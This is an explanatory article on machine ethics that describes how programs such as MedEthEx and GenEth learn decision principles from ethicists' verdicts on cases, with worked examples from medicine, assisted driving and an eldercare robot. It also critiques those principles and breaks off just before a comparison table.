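# Generating Ethical Principles from Cases by Computer

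## What it means to generate an ethical principle from cases

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. In one approach, researchers give a program a set of cases in which people have already said which action was better, and the program produces a general statement that fits those judgements and applies to new situations. These programs range from small rule learners of the 2000s to language models that write lists of principles in ordinary English.

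*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program meant to advise health workers. In its first training example, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it because of long-standing religious beliefs. His doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen judged that the doctor should accept, because the patient made a free and informed decision about his own body.

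That verdict settles one patient's case, and many general statements fit it. Perhaps doctors should always accept a competent adult's refusal, or only refusals based on religion, or only refusals made freely and with full understanding. In a second case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself against clear evidence that he has no cancer. The verdict in this case was to try again, so the first statement is false. A program that generates principles uses a fixed procedure to rule out statements in this way.

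A case is a described situation with a verdict on which of the available actions is better. A principle is a general statement that settles or guides the choice in cases beyond those it came from. To derive a principle from cases, a program needs a description of what matters in each one. Researchers supply this as ethically relevant features, which are aspects of an action that affect how right or wrong it is, such as the harm it does or the respect it shows for someone's choice.

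### Ross's duties and the missing rule

MedEthEx took its features from a tradition that goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) argued that people have several distinct duties, which do not all derive from a single duty. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven duties: keeping promises (fidelity), making good one's past wrongs (reparation), returning services (gratitude), matching happiness to merit (justice), improving the condition of others (beneficence), improving oneself, and not injuring others (non-maleficence). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010), he then folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, leaving five.

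Such duties often conflict. Ross thought he should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if that would let him prevent a serious accident. *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) gives a less obvious example. You have promised your elderly parents to clean their gutters today, and a friend to whom you owe a favour calls to say that her car has broken down. Fidelity is a reason to clean the gutters, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to do either.

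Ross offered no formula for this, writing that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is on the whole right or wrong. He compared this judgement to judging a poem's beauty, which nobody deduces from the poem's particular merits and defects. He did hold that not harming people is more binding than doing them good, and that one should not break a promise merely to produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000. Beyond that, he quoted Aristotle's view that the decision rests with perception.

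Many readers found this unsatisfying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John Rawls's 1971 complaint that a theory with no way of weighing its principles is only "half a conception". Anderson and colleagues objected on practical grounds that a person who relies on intuition can justify almost anything by declaring the duty in its favour the weightiest, and that a machine has no intuition to rely on. They also called the theory inconsistent, since one duty can make an act right while another makes it wrong. This last charge seems weak, because for Ross a prima facie duty gives an act only a tendency to be right, and two tendencies can oppose each other without contradiction, as two forces can when they act on one body.

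Anderson and colleagues set out to learn a decision principle from cases. Such a principle is a rule that takes in how far each action satisfies or violates each duty and returns the better action. Ross was aware of the need for such a rule, but he doubted that anyone could state general rules for the relative weight of duties, and he held that no act is ever right simply because it falls under some general description. A program that found a decision principle for all dilemmas would refute him, but success with one narrow type of dilemma leaves most of his position intact.

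### Lists and rules

MedEthEx covered one narrow type of case, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues scored each action on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores −2 on non-maleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on respect for autonomy. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1 on the same duties. The program uses the duty differential, which is how much more one action satisfies a duty than the other. The table lists the differentials for all four training cases, calculated as the better action's score minus the worse action's.

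| Training case | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Patient who has heard false rumours refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Cancer patient in denial refuses chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Patient whose doctor suspects depression refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

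An extensional definition of "the better action" lists the answer for each case: accept in this one, try again in that one. An intensional definition gives a rule, a condition that the better action must meet in every case. A list would be feasible for this one dilemma. Preventable harm has three levels (none, some, severe), so does the benefit at stake, and the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 18 possible cases, which an ethicist could judge in an afternoon. But lists grow quickly. A differential can take nine values, so three duties allow 729 combinations, and Ross's seven would allow almost 4.8 million. A list also has no answer for a case that nobody has entered, so covering unseen cases requires a rule.

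To find the rule, Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A rule that covers every positive example is complete, and a rule that covers no negative example is consistent. The four cases in the table were the positive examples. The negative examples were the same four with the actions swapped. The program produced four alternative conditions, and one action is preferable to another if its differentials meet any of them:

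- autonomy at least +3, whatever the other two;
- non-maleficence at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- non-maleficence at least +1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence at least +3 and autonomy at least −2.

Together, these inequalities mean that the health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some preventable harm or forfeit a large benefit, and should otherwise accept it. If the patient's decision is fully autonomous, trying again has an autonomy differential of −3, which no condition allows. If the decision is less than fully autonomous, the differential is −2, and trying again is preferable under the third condition when it would prevent any harm, and under the fourth when a large benefit is at stake.

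The rule applies beyond its training cases. Anderson and Anderson describe a religious patient who refuses an antibiotic when the likely complications are mild. The differentials are −2, −2 and +3, which match none of the four training cases, but the first condition covers them and the answer is to accept the refusal. By their account, the rule gave the correct answer in all 14 cases that the program had not seen. That is a good result from four examples, though the space of possible cases is small and very regular, and the standard of correctness came from the same bioethical discussion that had supplied the training verdicts. Anderson and colleagues note that other rules would also have fitted the four cases, and that their program favoured rules that constrain as few duties as possible. They call the reach of the second condition "somewhat speculative", since it extends to lower values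 than those of its training case only because no counterexample had been found there.

### Two levels

A system can use one part to find a principle and another to apply it. In the design of Anderson and colleagues, a trainer prompts an ethicist to describe the possible actions, score the duties and name the right action. It then stores the case and revises the rule. A separate decision procedure applies the rule to the scores for a new case to choose an action. In this two-level architecture, the trainer is the principle-generating level and the decision procedure is the behaviour-selecting level.

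The first level passes only the principle down to the second. In MedEthEx, the principle is a test on pairs of actions that returns true if the first is ethically preferable to the second. The lower level runs this test on the available actions, without needing an ethicist, and outputs the action that is preferable to all the others, if there is one. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, point out that an ordinary sorting procedure can use the same test as its comparison, so a machine can rank all its possible next actions. Cases that went wrong go back up to the first level, where someone judges the case, the trainer adds it to the store, and a revised principle is passed down. Other systems pass down different things, such as a ranking of reasons or a page of English sentences, but the division of labour is similar.

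The researchers break the work into four steps on their project site, Machine Ethics. They establish cases on which people agree, identify the features and duties in those cases, derive a principle that balances the duties, and build the principle into a system that uses it to choose and defend its actions. The first three steps belong to the upper level and the last to the lower. People do much of the work in the first two steps.

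Generating a principle from cases differs from writing a moral theory into a machine by hand, which Anderson and colleagues had also tried. Their program JEREMY follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. For each person affected by an action, the user estimates how pleasant the effect would be, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. Its principle comes from Jeremy Bentham, and verdicts on cases cannot change it. If ethicists object that, under this calculation, killing one unimportant person to save five important ones would be permissible, the programmer has to replace the theory.

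A principle generator learns from verdicts, as a system trained to imitate them does, but it produces a rule that a person can read. An imitator might return "accept" for the religious patient every time and contain no statement of why. Particularists, who hold that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of general principles, might see no defect in that. *Taking Principles Seriously*, an article on aligning AI systems with human values, contrasts systems that learn "bottom-up" from lay people's perceptions of fairness with "top-down" systems built on formalised principles, and treats imitation as the great strength of machine learning.

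### Reflective equilibrium

Several designers took their method from Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed starting from the considered judgements of competent people, which are judgements that informed and impartial people make confidently about real conflicts without consciously applying a theory. The next step is to find principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same verdict in each case. When a well-tested principle clashes with a judgement, people may decide on reflection that the judgement was mistaken. Rawls later called this procedure reflective equilibrium, after the state in which principles and judgements have been adjusted to each other until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow form, which fits principles to people's initial judgements with only minor corrections,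 from a wide form, in which people also weigh rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may revise any of their initial judgements.

In MedEthEx, new verdicts change the principle, but the principle never changes a verdict, so the result is closer to the narrow form of reflective equilibrium. Anderson and colleagues also allowed invented cases, whereas Rawls had insisted on real ones. Rawls warned that there are "no mechanical methods of discovery" for principles. A rule learner is a mechanical method, although it starts only after people have chosen the features and given the verdicts.

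### What an explicit principle is for

Designers who generate a principle from cases mainly want a system that can explain its decisions. MedEthEx's rule shows which condition decided a case, for instance that the patient's refusal of treatment was not fully autonomous and would lead to serious harm. But the explanation is only as good as the scores it relies on. Before the rule can be applied, someone has to judge whether a religious refusal is fully autonomous while one based on a rumour is not, and much of the ethical difficulty lies in that judgement.

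An explicit rule is also easier to correct. If a new verdict contradicts it, the designer can see which condition wrongly covered the case and tighten that condition. Tightening doesn't help when two cases have identical scores but ethicists judge them differently. Anderson and Anderson conclude that the description of the cases must then be missing a feature or using too coarse a scale, an idea behind their later program GenEth.

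The method's remaining attraction is that it can handle cases outside its training set, but only if they are new combinations of features the designers have already chosen. Suppose the religious patient's untreated infection endangered other people. MedEthEx scores harm to the patient but cannot record harm to anyone else, so it would still recommend accepting the refusal. The method also depends on agreement among ethicists, because the program learns its answers from them. Anderson and Anderson accept this limit, and would probably not let machines act at all where ethicists have reached no consensus on how to behave.

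## GenEth: learning a principle from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson and colleagues chose MedEthEx's duties in advance from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress that lists four. They kept non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, and left out justice, which their dilemma did not involve. The program learned, from four of the 18 possible cases, when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment.

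Michael and Susan Anderson's later program, GenEth (2014), learns rules of the same form, but it starts without any duties and adds them as an ethicist enters cases.

### Why fixed weights fail

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight. It would multiply each duty differential by the weight, add the products, and prefer whichever action came out ahead. Anderson and colleagues rejected this method because weights cannot express how the duties relate to each other, and their four training cases bear them out. Call the weights n (non-maleficence), b (beneficence) and a (autonomy). The better action has to come out ahead, so the weighted total must be positive in every case:

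- religious patient, antibiotic: −4n − 4b + 3a > 0
- false rumours, symptom relief: −2b + 2a > 0
- cancer patient in denial: 2n + 2b − 2a > 0
- suspected depression, surgery: 4b − 2a > 0

The cancer case requires n + b to be greater than a, and the antibiotic case requires 3a to be greater than 4(n + b). Together, these require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is possible only if a is negative. A negative weight would count respect for autonomy against an action, which is absurd, and the other two cases also rule it out. The rumours case requires b to be less than a, and the surgery case requires b to be greater than a/2. When a is negative, a/2 is greater than a, so no value of b satisfies both.

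The doctor should challenge the cancer patient's refusal when the stakes are moderate, which requires a low weight on autonomy, but should accept the religious patient's refusal even though it will probably kill him, which requires a high one. A fully autonomous refusal acts more like a veto than a weight. The rule that MedEthEx learned can express this because one of its four conditions accepts any action with an autonomy differential of at least +3, however badly it does on the other duties.

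This argument depends on the scale. Accepting a refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is less so, a small gap for such a large moral difference. If the antibiotic case had an autonomy differential of 6 instead of 3, weights of 2, 3 and 4 for n, b and a would reproduce all four verdicts. So the cases rule out fixed weights on the scale that Anderson and colleagues used, but other scales might allow them. However, choosing a scale to make the weights work would mean writing the veto into the scores by hand.

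### Five kinds of object

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe every dilemma with five kinds of object, all made of integers.

- A feature is an integer that gives the degree to which something ethically relevant, such as harm, is present in an action (positive) or absent from it (negative).
- A duty is a duty either to maximise or to minimise one feature. Its integer gives the degree to which an action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative). For a duty to maximise, this is the feature's own value, and for a duty to minimise, it is that value with the sign reversed.
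- An action is a tuple, or ordered list, of duty values.
- A case is a tuple of duty differentials between two actions. A positive case is the better action minus the worse one. Subtracting the other way round gives the negative case, with every sign reversed.
- A principle is a tuple of tuples, and each inner tuple holds one lower bound for every duty differential.

The principle works as a test p on two actions. With n duties and m inner tuples, p(a₁, a₂) returns true if

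(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ).

Here Δd₁ is the first action's value on duty 1 minus the second action's, and v₁,₁ is a lower bound on this differential. Each bracket is a clause, and the test returns true if any clause holds. A bound set to the lowest possible differential excludes nothing, so a verbal statement of the clause omits duties with such bounds.

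Since all the bounds are lower bounds, doing better on a duty can never make an action lose a comparison it would otherwise have won. This is sensible for harm or collisions. It also means a feature cannot count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another, unless the ethicist splits it into two features.

### Four driving cases, step by step

In Anderson and Anderson's worked example, a car can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The two actions are to take control and not to take control. The duties are to maximise five features, always in this order: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. The table gives all six training cases.

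| Case | Take control | Do not take control | Better action | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change: the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Do not take | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Weaving: the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| Hospital: the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Do not take | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
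| Hay bale: the driver brakes for a bale, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| Heavy speeding: the driver is far over the limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| Pedestrian: the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

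The lane-change case involves only the first three features, so when the ethicist enters it, the program stores (0, 0, 2) and generates the negative case (0, 0, −2). Duty values so far run from −1 to 1 and differentials from −2 to 2. The program starts with the most general principle, ((−2, −2, −2)), which returns true for every pair of actions. It then raises the lower bounds until the principle no longer covers the negative case. Raising the autonomy bound by one step is enough, which gives ((−2, −2, −1)), or "autonomy at least −1".

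A bound of 2 would also separate the two cases, but it would cover almost nothing else. GenEth searches for the most general principle that fits, so it uses −1. The principle therefore also returns true when the first action is slightly worse on autonomy than the second, although no ethicist has judged such a case.

The weaving case adds a positive case, (0, 2, −2), and a negative case, (0, −2, 2), and the program starts again from ((−2, −2, −2)). To exclude both negative cases, it raises the lane and autonomy bounds to −1. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), still covers the lane change but not the weaving case, whose autonomy differential is −2. The program therefore adds a second clause with the lowest bounds and raises its lane bound to 1. The principle is now ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)). One action is preferable to another if its lane differential is at least 1, or if its lane and autonomy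 differentials are both at least −1.

The hospital case introduces speed and harm to persons, so the tuples grow to five places. The principle stays the same because the clause with the two bounds of −1 already covers (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) and neither clause covers that tuple's negative.

The hay-bale case needs wider scales. To score it, the ethicist extends the values for collision and harm to the range −2 to 2, so their differentials now run from −4 to 4. The case causes two problems for the existing principle. Its negative, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), satisfies the clause with the two bounds of −1, so the program adds a harm bound of −3 to that clause. The positive case, (1, 0, −2, 0, 4), satisfies neither clause, so the program adds a third. The principle after four cases is

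((−4, 1, −2, −2, −4), (−4, −1, −1, −2, −3), (1, −2, −2, −2, −4)).

The paper prints −4 for the speed bounds, but this makes no difference because the lowest speed differential at this stage is −2. In words, one action is preferable to another if its lane differential is at least 1, if its collision differential is at least 1, or if its lane and autonomy differentials are both at least −1 and its harm differential is at least −3.

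The new clause shows how little information the program has. The hay-bale verdict presumably rests on the danger to the driver, which has a differential of 4. The clause "harm at least 1" would have fitted all four cases just as well, but the program's search reached the collision bound first.

### When two verdicts contradict each other

If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores, the positive tuple of one case is the negative tuple of the other. No set of bounds can both cover and exclude that tuple. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to correct a verdict, widen a scale or add a feature.

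GenEth also learned a principle for a dilemma about medication, which required first a wider scale and then a new feature. A patient refuses to take a drug when reminded, and the system can notify an overseer or not. The duties are to minimise harm, maximise benefit and maximise respect for autonomy. When the drug would bring only a small benefit, the better action is not to notify. Notifying scores (0, 1, −1) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 1), so the positive case is (0, −2, 2). When the drug would remove debilitating symptoms, the better action is to notify. On the same scale, this positive case would be (0, 2, −2), the negative of the first. The ethicist therefore widens the scale for benefit, and the second case becomes (0, 4, −2).

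In the next case, the patient does not respond to the reminder at all. The benefit is again small, but the better action is to notify the overseer, who needs to know that the patient is not responding. The positive case is again (0, 2, −2). A wider scale does not help, since the benefit is the same as in the original case. The ethicist instead adds a new feature, interaction with the patient, so the new case becomes (0, 2, −2, 2) and the original becomes (0, −2, 2, 0).

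This is useful because it makes ethicists name the difference they are responding to, but it is a weak check on their verdicts. An ethicist who has misjudged a case can always invent a feature that sets it apart, and the program will accept the feature and find a principle that fits. The program does reject a case in which the supposedly better action is no better than the other on any duty, but the ethicist can choose a feature that passes this test.

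### The principle from all six cases

From the six driving cases, GenEth learned a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if its differentials satisfy any of them:

- lane clause: lane at least 1;
- collision clause: collision at least 1;
- harm clause: harm at least 1;
- speed clause: speed at least 1 and harm at least −1;
- tolerance clause: lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1.

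Anderson and Anderson paraphrase the principle roughly as follows: staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They add that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would do, and that more cases would refine the result.

Checked by hand, the principle fits all its training cases. The tolerance clause covers the lane change, the lane clause covers weaving, and the speed clause covers heavy speeding. The harm clause covers the hospital and pedestrian cases, and the hay bale case satisfies both the collision clause and the harm clause. (Anderson and Anderson's list swaps the clauses for the lane change and heavy speeding, apparently by mistake.) None of the six negative cases satisfies any clause. So the principle is complete and consistent, but not minimal,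 because without the collision clause it would still cover all six positive cases.

The results are less reassuring outside the training data. If a driver is only slightly over the speed limit, the speed scores might be 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver alone. The differentials for taking control are then (0, 0, −2, 2, 0), which satisfy the speed clause, while the reverse comparison satisfies no clause. The car would therefore take over from a mild speeder. An ethicist who disagreed could enter the case, and that one verdict would repair the rule: the program would raise the bound in the speed clause to 3, which still admits heavy speeding, where the differential is 4. Anderson and Anderson intend the method to work this way.

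The principle does not determine whether to take control in a simple instance of the dilemma it is meant to resolve, where a driver is about to hit an empty parked car and no one is in danger. Taking control scores (1, 0, −1, 0, 0) and not taking control scores (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The differentials for taking control are (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), which satisfy the collision clause. The differentials for not taking control are (−2, 0, 2, 0, 0), which satisfy the tolerance clause because it has no bound on collisions. The principle therefore returns true in both directions.

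### Can a machine sort its actions with this principle?

A car that only chooses whether to take control compares two actions. Most machines have more options, and the Andersons propose that a machine should sort them, using the principle to compare each pair. Sorting works only if the comparison is transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C.

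In 2006, Anderson and colleagues listed transitivity among the properties that nobody had yet established for the relationships between duties. In 2014, Anderson and Anderson wrote that a principle can define a transitive relation, which divides a set of actions into ordered groups whose members are equally preferable. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they repeated the claim and printed the same six-case principle, which does not define such a relation.

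The test p is supposed to return true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. But comparing an action with itself gives differentials of zero, which satisfy the tolerance clause, so under a strict reading every action would be preferable to itself. It is more charitable to read "preferable" as "at least as good as". Suppose three actions are alike except for their lane-keeping scores, which are −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

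| Comparison | Lane differential | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | −1 | True, by the tolerance clause |
| B with C | −1 | True, by the tolerance clause |
| A with C | −2 | False |

In the opposite direction, the lane clause returns true for all three pairs. A therefore ties with B, B ties with C, and C beats A. No division into groups of equals can represent this, because B would have to share a group with both A and C.

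The fault comes from the learning step that stops as soon as it has excluded the negative cases. No training case has a lane differential of −1, so the tolerance clause allows a one-point deficit, but not the two-point deficit that results from adding two of them. A verdict that C is better than B would raise the lane bound to 0 and repair this example, but the bounds of −1 on autonomy, speed and harm would leave the same gap for those duties.

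A sorting program's result can therefore depend on the order in which the actions arrive. Suppose the program compares neighbours and swaps them only when the first is not at least as good as the second. If the actions arrive as A, B, C, it makes no swaps and leaves A, the worst of the three, in first place. If they arrive as C, B, A, it again makes no swaps and leaves C first. A program that swaps neighbours whenever the second is at least as good as the first, and repeats until no swaps remain, would never stop.

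The principle fails more seriously when duties conflict. Suppose a car can stay in its lane and hit a hay bale, scoring (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0), or leave its lane and miss the bale, scoring (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Staying has differentials of (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0) and satisfies the lane clause. Leaving has differentials of (2, −2, 0, 0, 0) and satisfies the collision clause. The principle therefore returns true whichever action is tested against the other. The same happens when the stakes are higher. If a person is standing in the lane instead of a bale, and the harm scores are −2 for staying and 2 for leaving, staying still satisfies the lane clause and leaving satisfies the harm clause. A machine that treats this as a tie and breaks ties at random will run the person over half the time.

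All of this is compatible with the claim that the principle is complete and consistent, because those properties concern only the training cases, and lane-keeping doesn't conflict with collisions or harm in any of them. Ross's problem was how to weigh conflicting duties. The six verdicts settle how to weigh the driver's autonomy against other duties and speed against harm. For the conflicts they leave open, the principle returns true in both directions, which can be mistaken for an answer.

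Comparing every action with every other is safer than sorting. One action strictly beats another if the test returns true for it and false in the reverse direction, and the machine can keep every action that nothing strictly beats. With the six-case principle, at least one action always survives, because strict wins cannot form a circle. An action can strictly beat another only if it is no worse on collisions, lane-keeping and harm, so all the actions in a circle would have to be equal on those three. By the same reasoning they would then have to be equal on speed, and every win would have to come from autonomy, which is impossible in a circle. But the survivors may include actions that nobody would choose. In the lane-keeping example, B survives alongside C, although C is better in the only respect in which they differ. Used this way, the principle removes some bad actions, but something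 else has to choose among the rest.

### Decision trees and support vector machines

Anderson and Anderson considered other learning methods and give two main reasons for choosing inductive logic programming. It can represent relationships between duties that fixed weights cannot, and its output can be used to explain a system's decisions. Each clause can be traced to the cases it covers, so a system can justify an action by citing the clause that selected it and describing a similar case on which ethicists agreed. GenEth displays these links as a graph, next to the clauses in ordinary English. Anderson and Anderson add that the method seems better suited to ethics than statistical methods are, because agreed examples are scarce.

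A support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by a boundary, can also learn rules that no fixed weights can express. Anderson and Anderson object that its explanatory power is "next to nil". Researchers can extract rules from the boundary afterwards, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, and some extraction methods need training cases of their own, which a project with six cases cannot spare. GenEth's own clauses overlap badly enough to favour both sides of a comparison, which weakens the objection about overlap and gaps.

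A decision tree, which sorts examples using a series of questions about their features, produces readable rules. Anderson and Anderson grant that this method seems more rigorous than GenEth's. But they report that, however the program chooses the questions, a tree built from the driving cases gives a rule that is harder to read and covers fewer cases outside the training set. They give no figures, and wider coverage is an advantage only if the answers are right. A narrower rule would return true less often for pairs of actions that no ethicist has judged.

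Anderson and Anderson also defend using plain lists of numbers instead of predicate logic, which is more expressive and can describe relations between objects. One standard complaint is that such lists fix the set of attributes in advance, but GenEth's set of features and their ranges grow and shrink with the cases. The other complaint is that rules can only be functions of those attributes, to which Anderson and Anderson reply that ethical principles do not seem to need anything more. They leave time and probability out of the features and assign them to whatever part of the system calculates an action's scores.

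*METHAD*, a later adviser on medical ethics, returned to numerical weights. Its developers used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random guesses and combines and alters the best ones, to find the network connection weights that brought METHAD's recommendations closest to those of human ethicists. Users can inspect each weight, but a set of weights is not a statement like MedEthEx's rule about refusals.

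### Whose intuitions, and what the numbers mean

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) accept that machines should follow explicit principles but object to learning them from ethicists' intuitions. They argue that irrelevant details of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists are no more reliable than other people. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite studied whether ethicists behave consistently with their own beliefs, not whether their judgements about cases are sound.

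Hooker and Kim also criticize the scoring of autonomy. In their example, a company gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price for 10,000 shareholders. To forbid this, they say, the program would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason why the value of one person's autonomy should depend on how many others stand to gain.

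That arithmetic assumes the program adds up the duties, but the Andersons' principles do not add them. Every condition in MedEthEx's rule requires an autonomy differential of at least −2, so an action that is three or four points worse on autonomy fails no matter how large its benefit. This protection comes from the training verdicts, and other verdicts can produce a principle without it. For example, the lane, collision, harm and speed clauses in the driving principle do not limit how far an action may violate someone's autonomy.

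The scores are another difficulty. Anderson and colleagues combined an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level for each duty. With only five levels, small gains for 10,000 shareholders and a large gain for one patient could both score +2 on beneficence. The program would then treat them as the same, unless an ethicist gave opposite verdicts on two such cases, which would force a new distinction.

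## The eldercare robot: choosing behaviour with a learned principle

A GenEth principle can compare two actions only after someone has scored them. A robot has to compute the scores itself, and it usually has more than two options. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) proposes a design for this, called case-supported principle-based behaviour, and describes a simulated robot and a real one that use it in eldercare. The designers first obtain the principle from cases on which ethicists agree. The robot then scores each available action on each duty, sorts the actions with the principle and performs the one that comes first. It repeats this as the situation changes.

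Some other systems only block bad actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoes a use of lethal force if it would break a prohibition. The eldercare robot uses its principle to rank all its main activities, including charging its battery, and choose among them. A ranking can make a robot go and help someone, which a veto cannot do. Anderson and Anderson argue that even basic choices have an ethical side, since a machine that stays awake uses more energy and wears out sooner.

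### EthEl, the medication reminder

The first version was EthEl ("ethical eldercare"), which reminds a patient to take medication. Anderson and Anderson programmed its principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics (*Robot Be Good*, 2010). The robot has three duties: to make sure the patient gets the benefit of the drug, to prevent the harm that missing it might cause, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assume to be a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often, or reporting a refusal too soon, would violate the third duty.

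An overseer, typically a physician, first enters the time the drug is due, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, the greatest benefit that could come from taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the duty values change over time. For example, if missing a drug causes level 2 harm after four hours and the harm rises evenly, it reaches level 1 after two hours.

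The learned principle is that a healthcare robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever it would otherwise fail to prevent harm or would severely violate its duty to promote the patient's welfare. The robot issues a reminder as soon as the values make reminding preferable to not reminding. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. If a patient skips a drug that does a little good, and skipping it does no harm, the robot will therefore issue reminders but will not notify the overseer.

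Anderson and Anderson also use the name EthEl for a more capable robot that they imagine working in an assisted-living facility. It fetches a nurse for a resident in distress and brings another resident a book he can't reach. It lets a resident postpone his medication once but tells a nurse when he ignores the second reminder. This robot would need a more complicated principle than the reminder system's.

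### Six actions and seven duties

The later robot has a wider range of behaviour, though still a small one. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list its six actions:

- charge: recharge a low battery until it has enough power;
- remind: tell the patient that a medication is due, fetch it and bring it;
- engage: approach a patient who has not moved for some time;
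- warn: tell a patient who refuses medication, or does not respond to being engaged, that the robot will notify an overseer;
- notify: contact the overseer if a warning has had no positive response;
- seek task: return to a waiting position when there is nothing to do.

The seven duties are to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The project's ethicist developed them with GenEth.

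The robot reduces its sensor data and the overseer's input to ten true-or-false perceptions: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning. A decision tree uses these values to score every action on every duty. The ethicist supplied example situations with the correct scores, and a learning program built the tree from them. The principle that compares the scored actions is also learned.

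### One decision in numbers

Suppose a medication is due, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The other six perceptions are false. Liao and colleagues give the scores for this situation. As in GenEth, a positive number means the action satisfies the duty, so the +1 for warning in the harm row means that warning helps to minimise harm.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
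|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Harm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's principle has ten clauses of the kind that GenEth learns. Five of them matter here:

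- harm clause: harm at least 1, commitments at least −1, good at least −2 and immobility at least 0;
- benefit clause: good at least 1, readiness at least −3 and everything else at least 0;
- tolerance clause: readiness at least −1 and everything else at least 0;
- commitment clause: commitments at least 1, readiness at least −3, good at least −2, and harm and immobility at least 0;
- charging clause: readiness at least 3, good at least −2 and everything else at least 0.

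Sorting the actions puts warning first. The next table compares each action with the one ranked directly below it, listing the duties in the same order as before.

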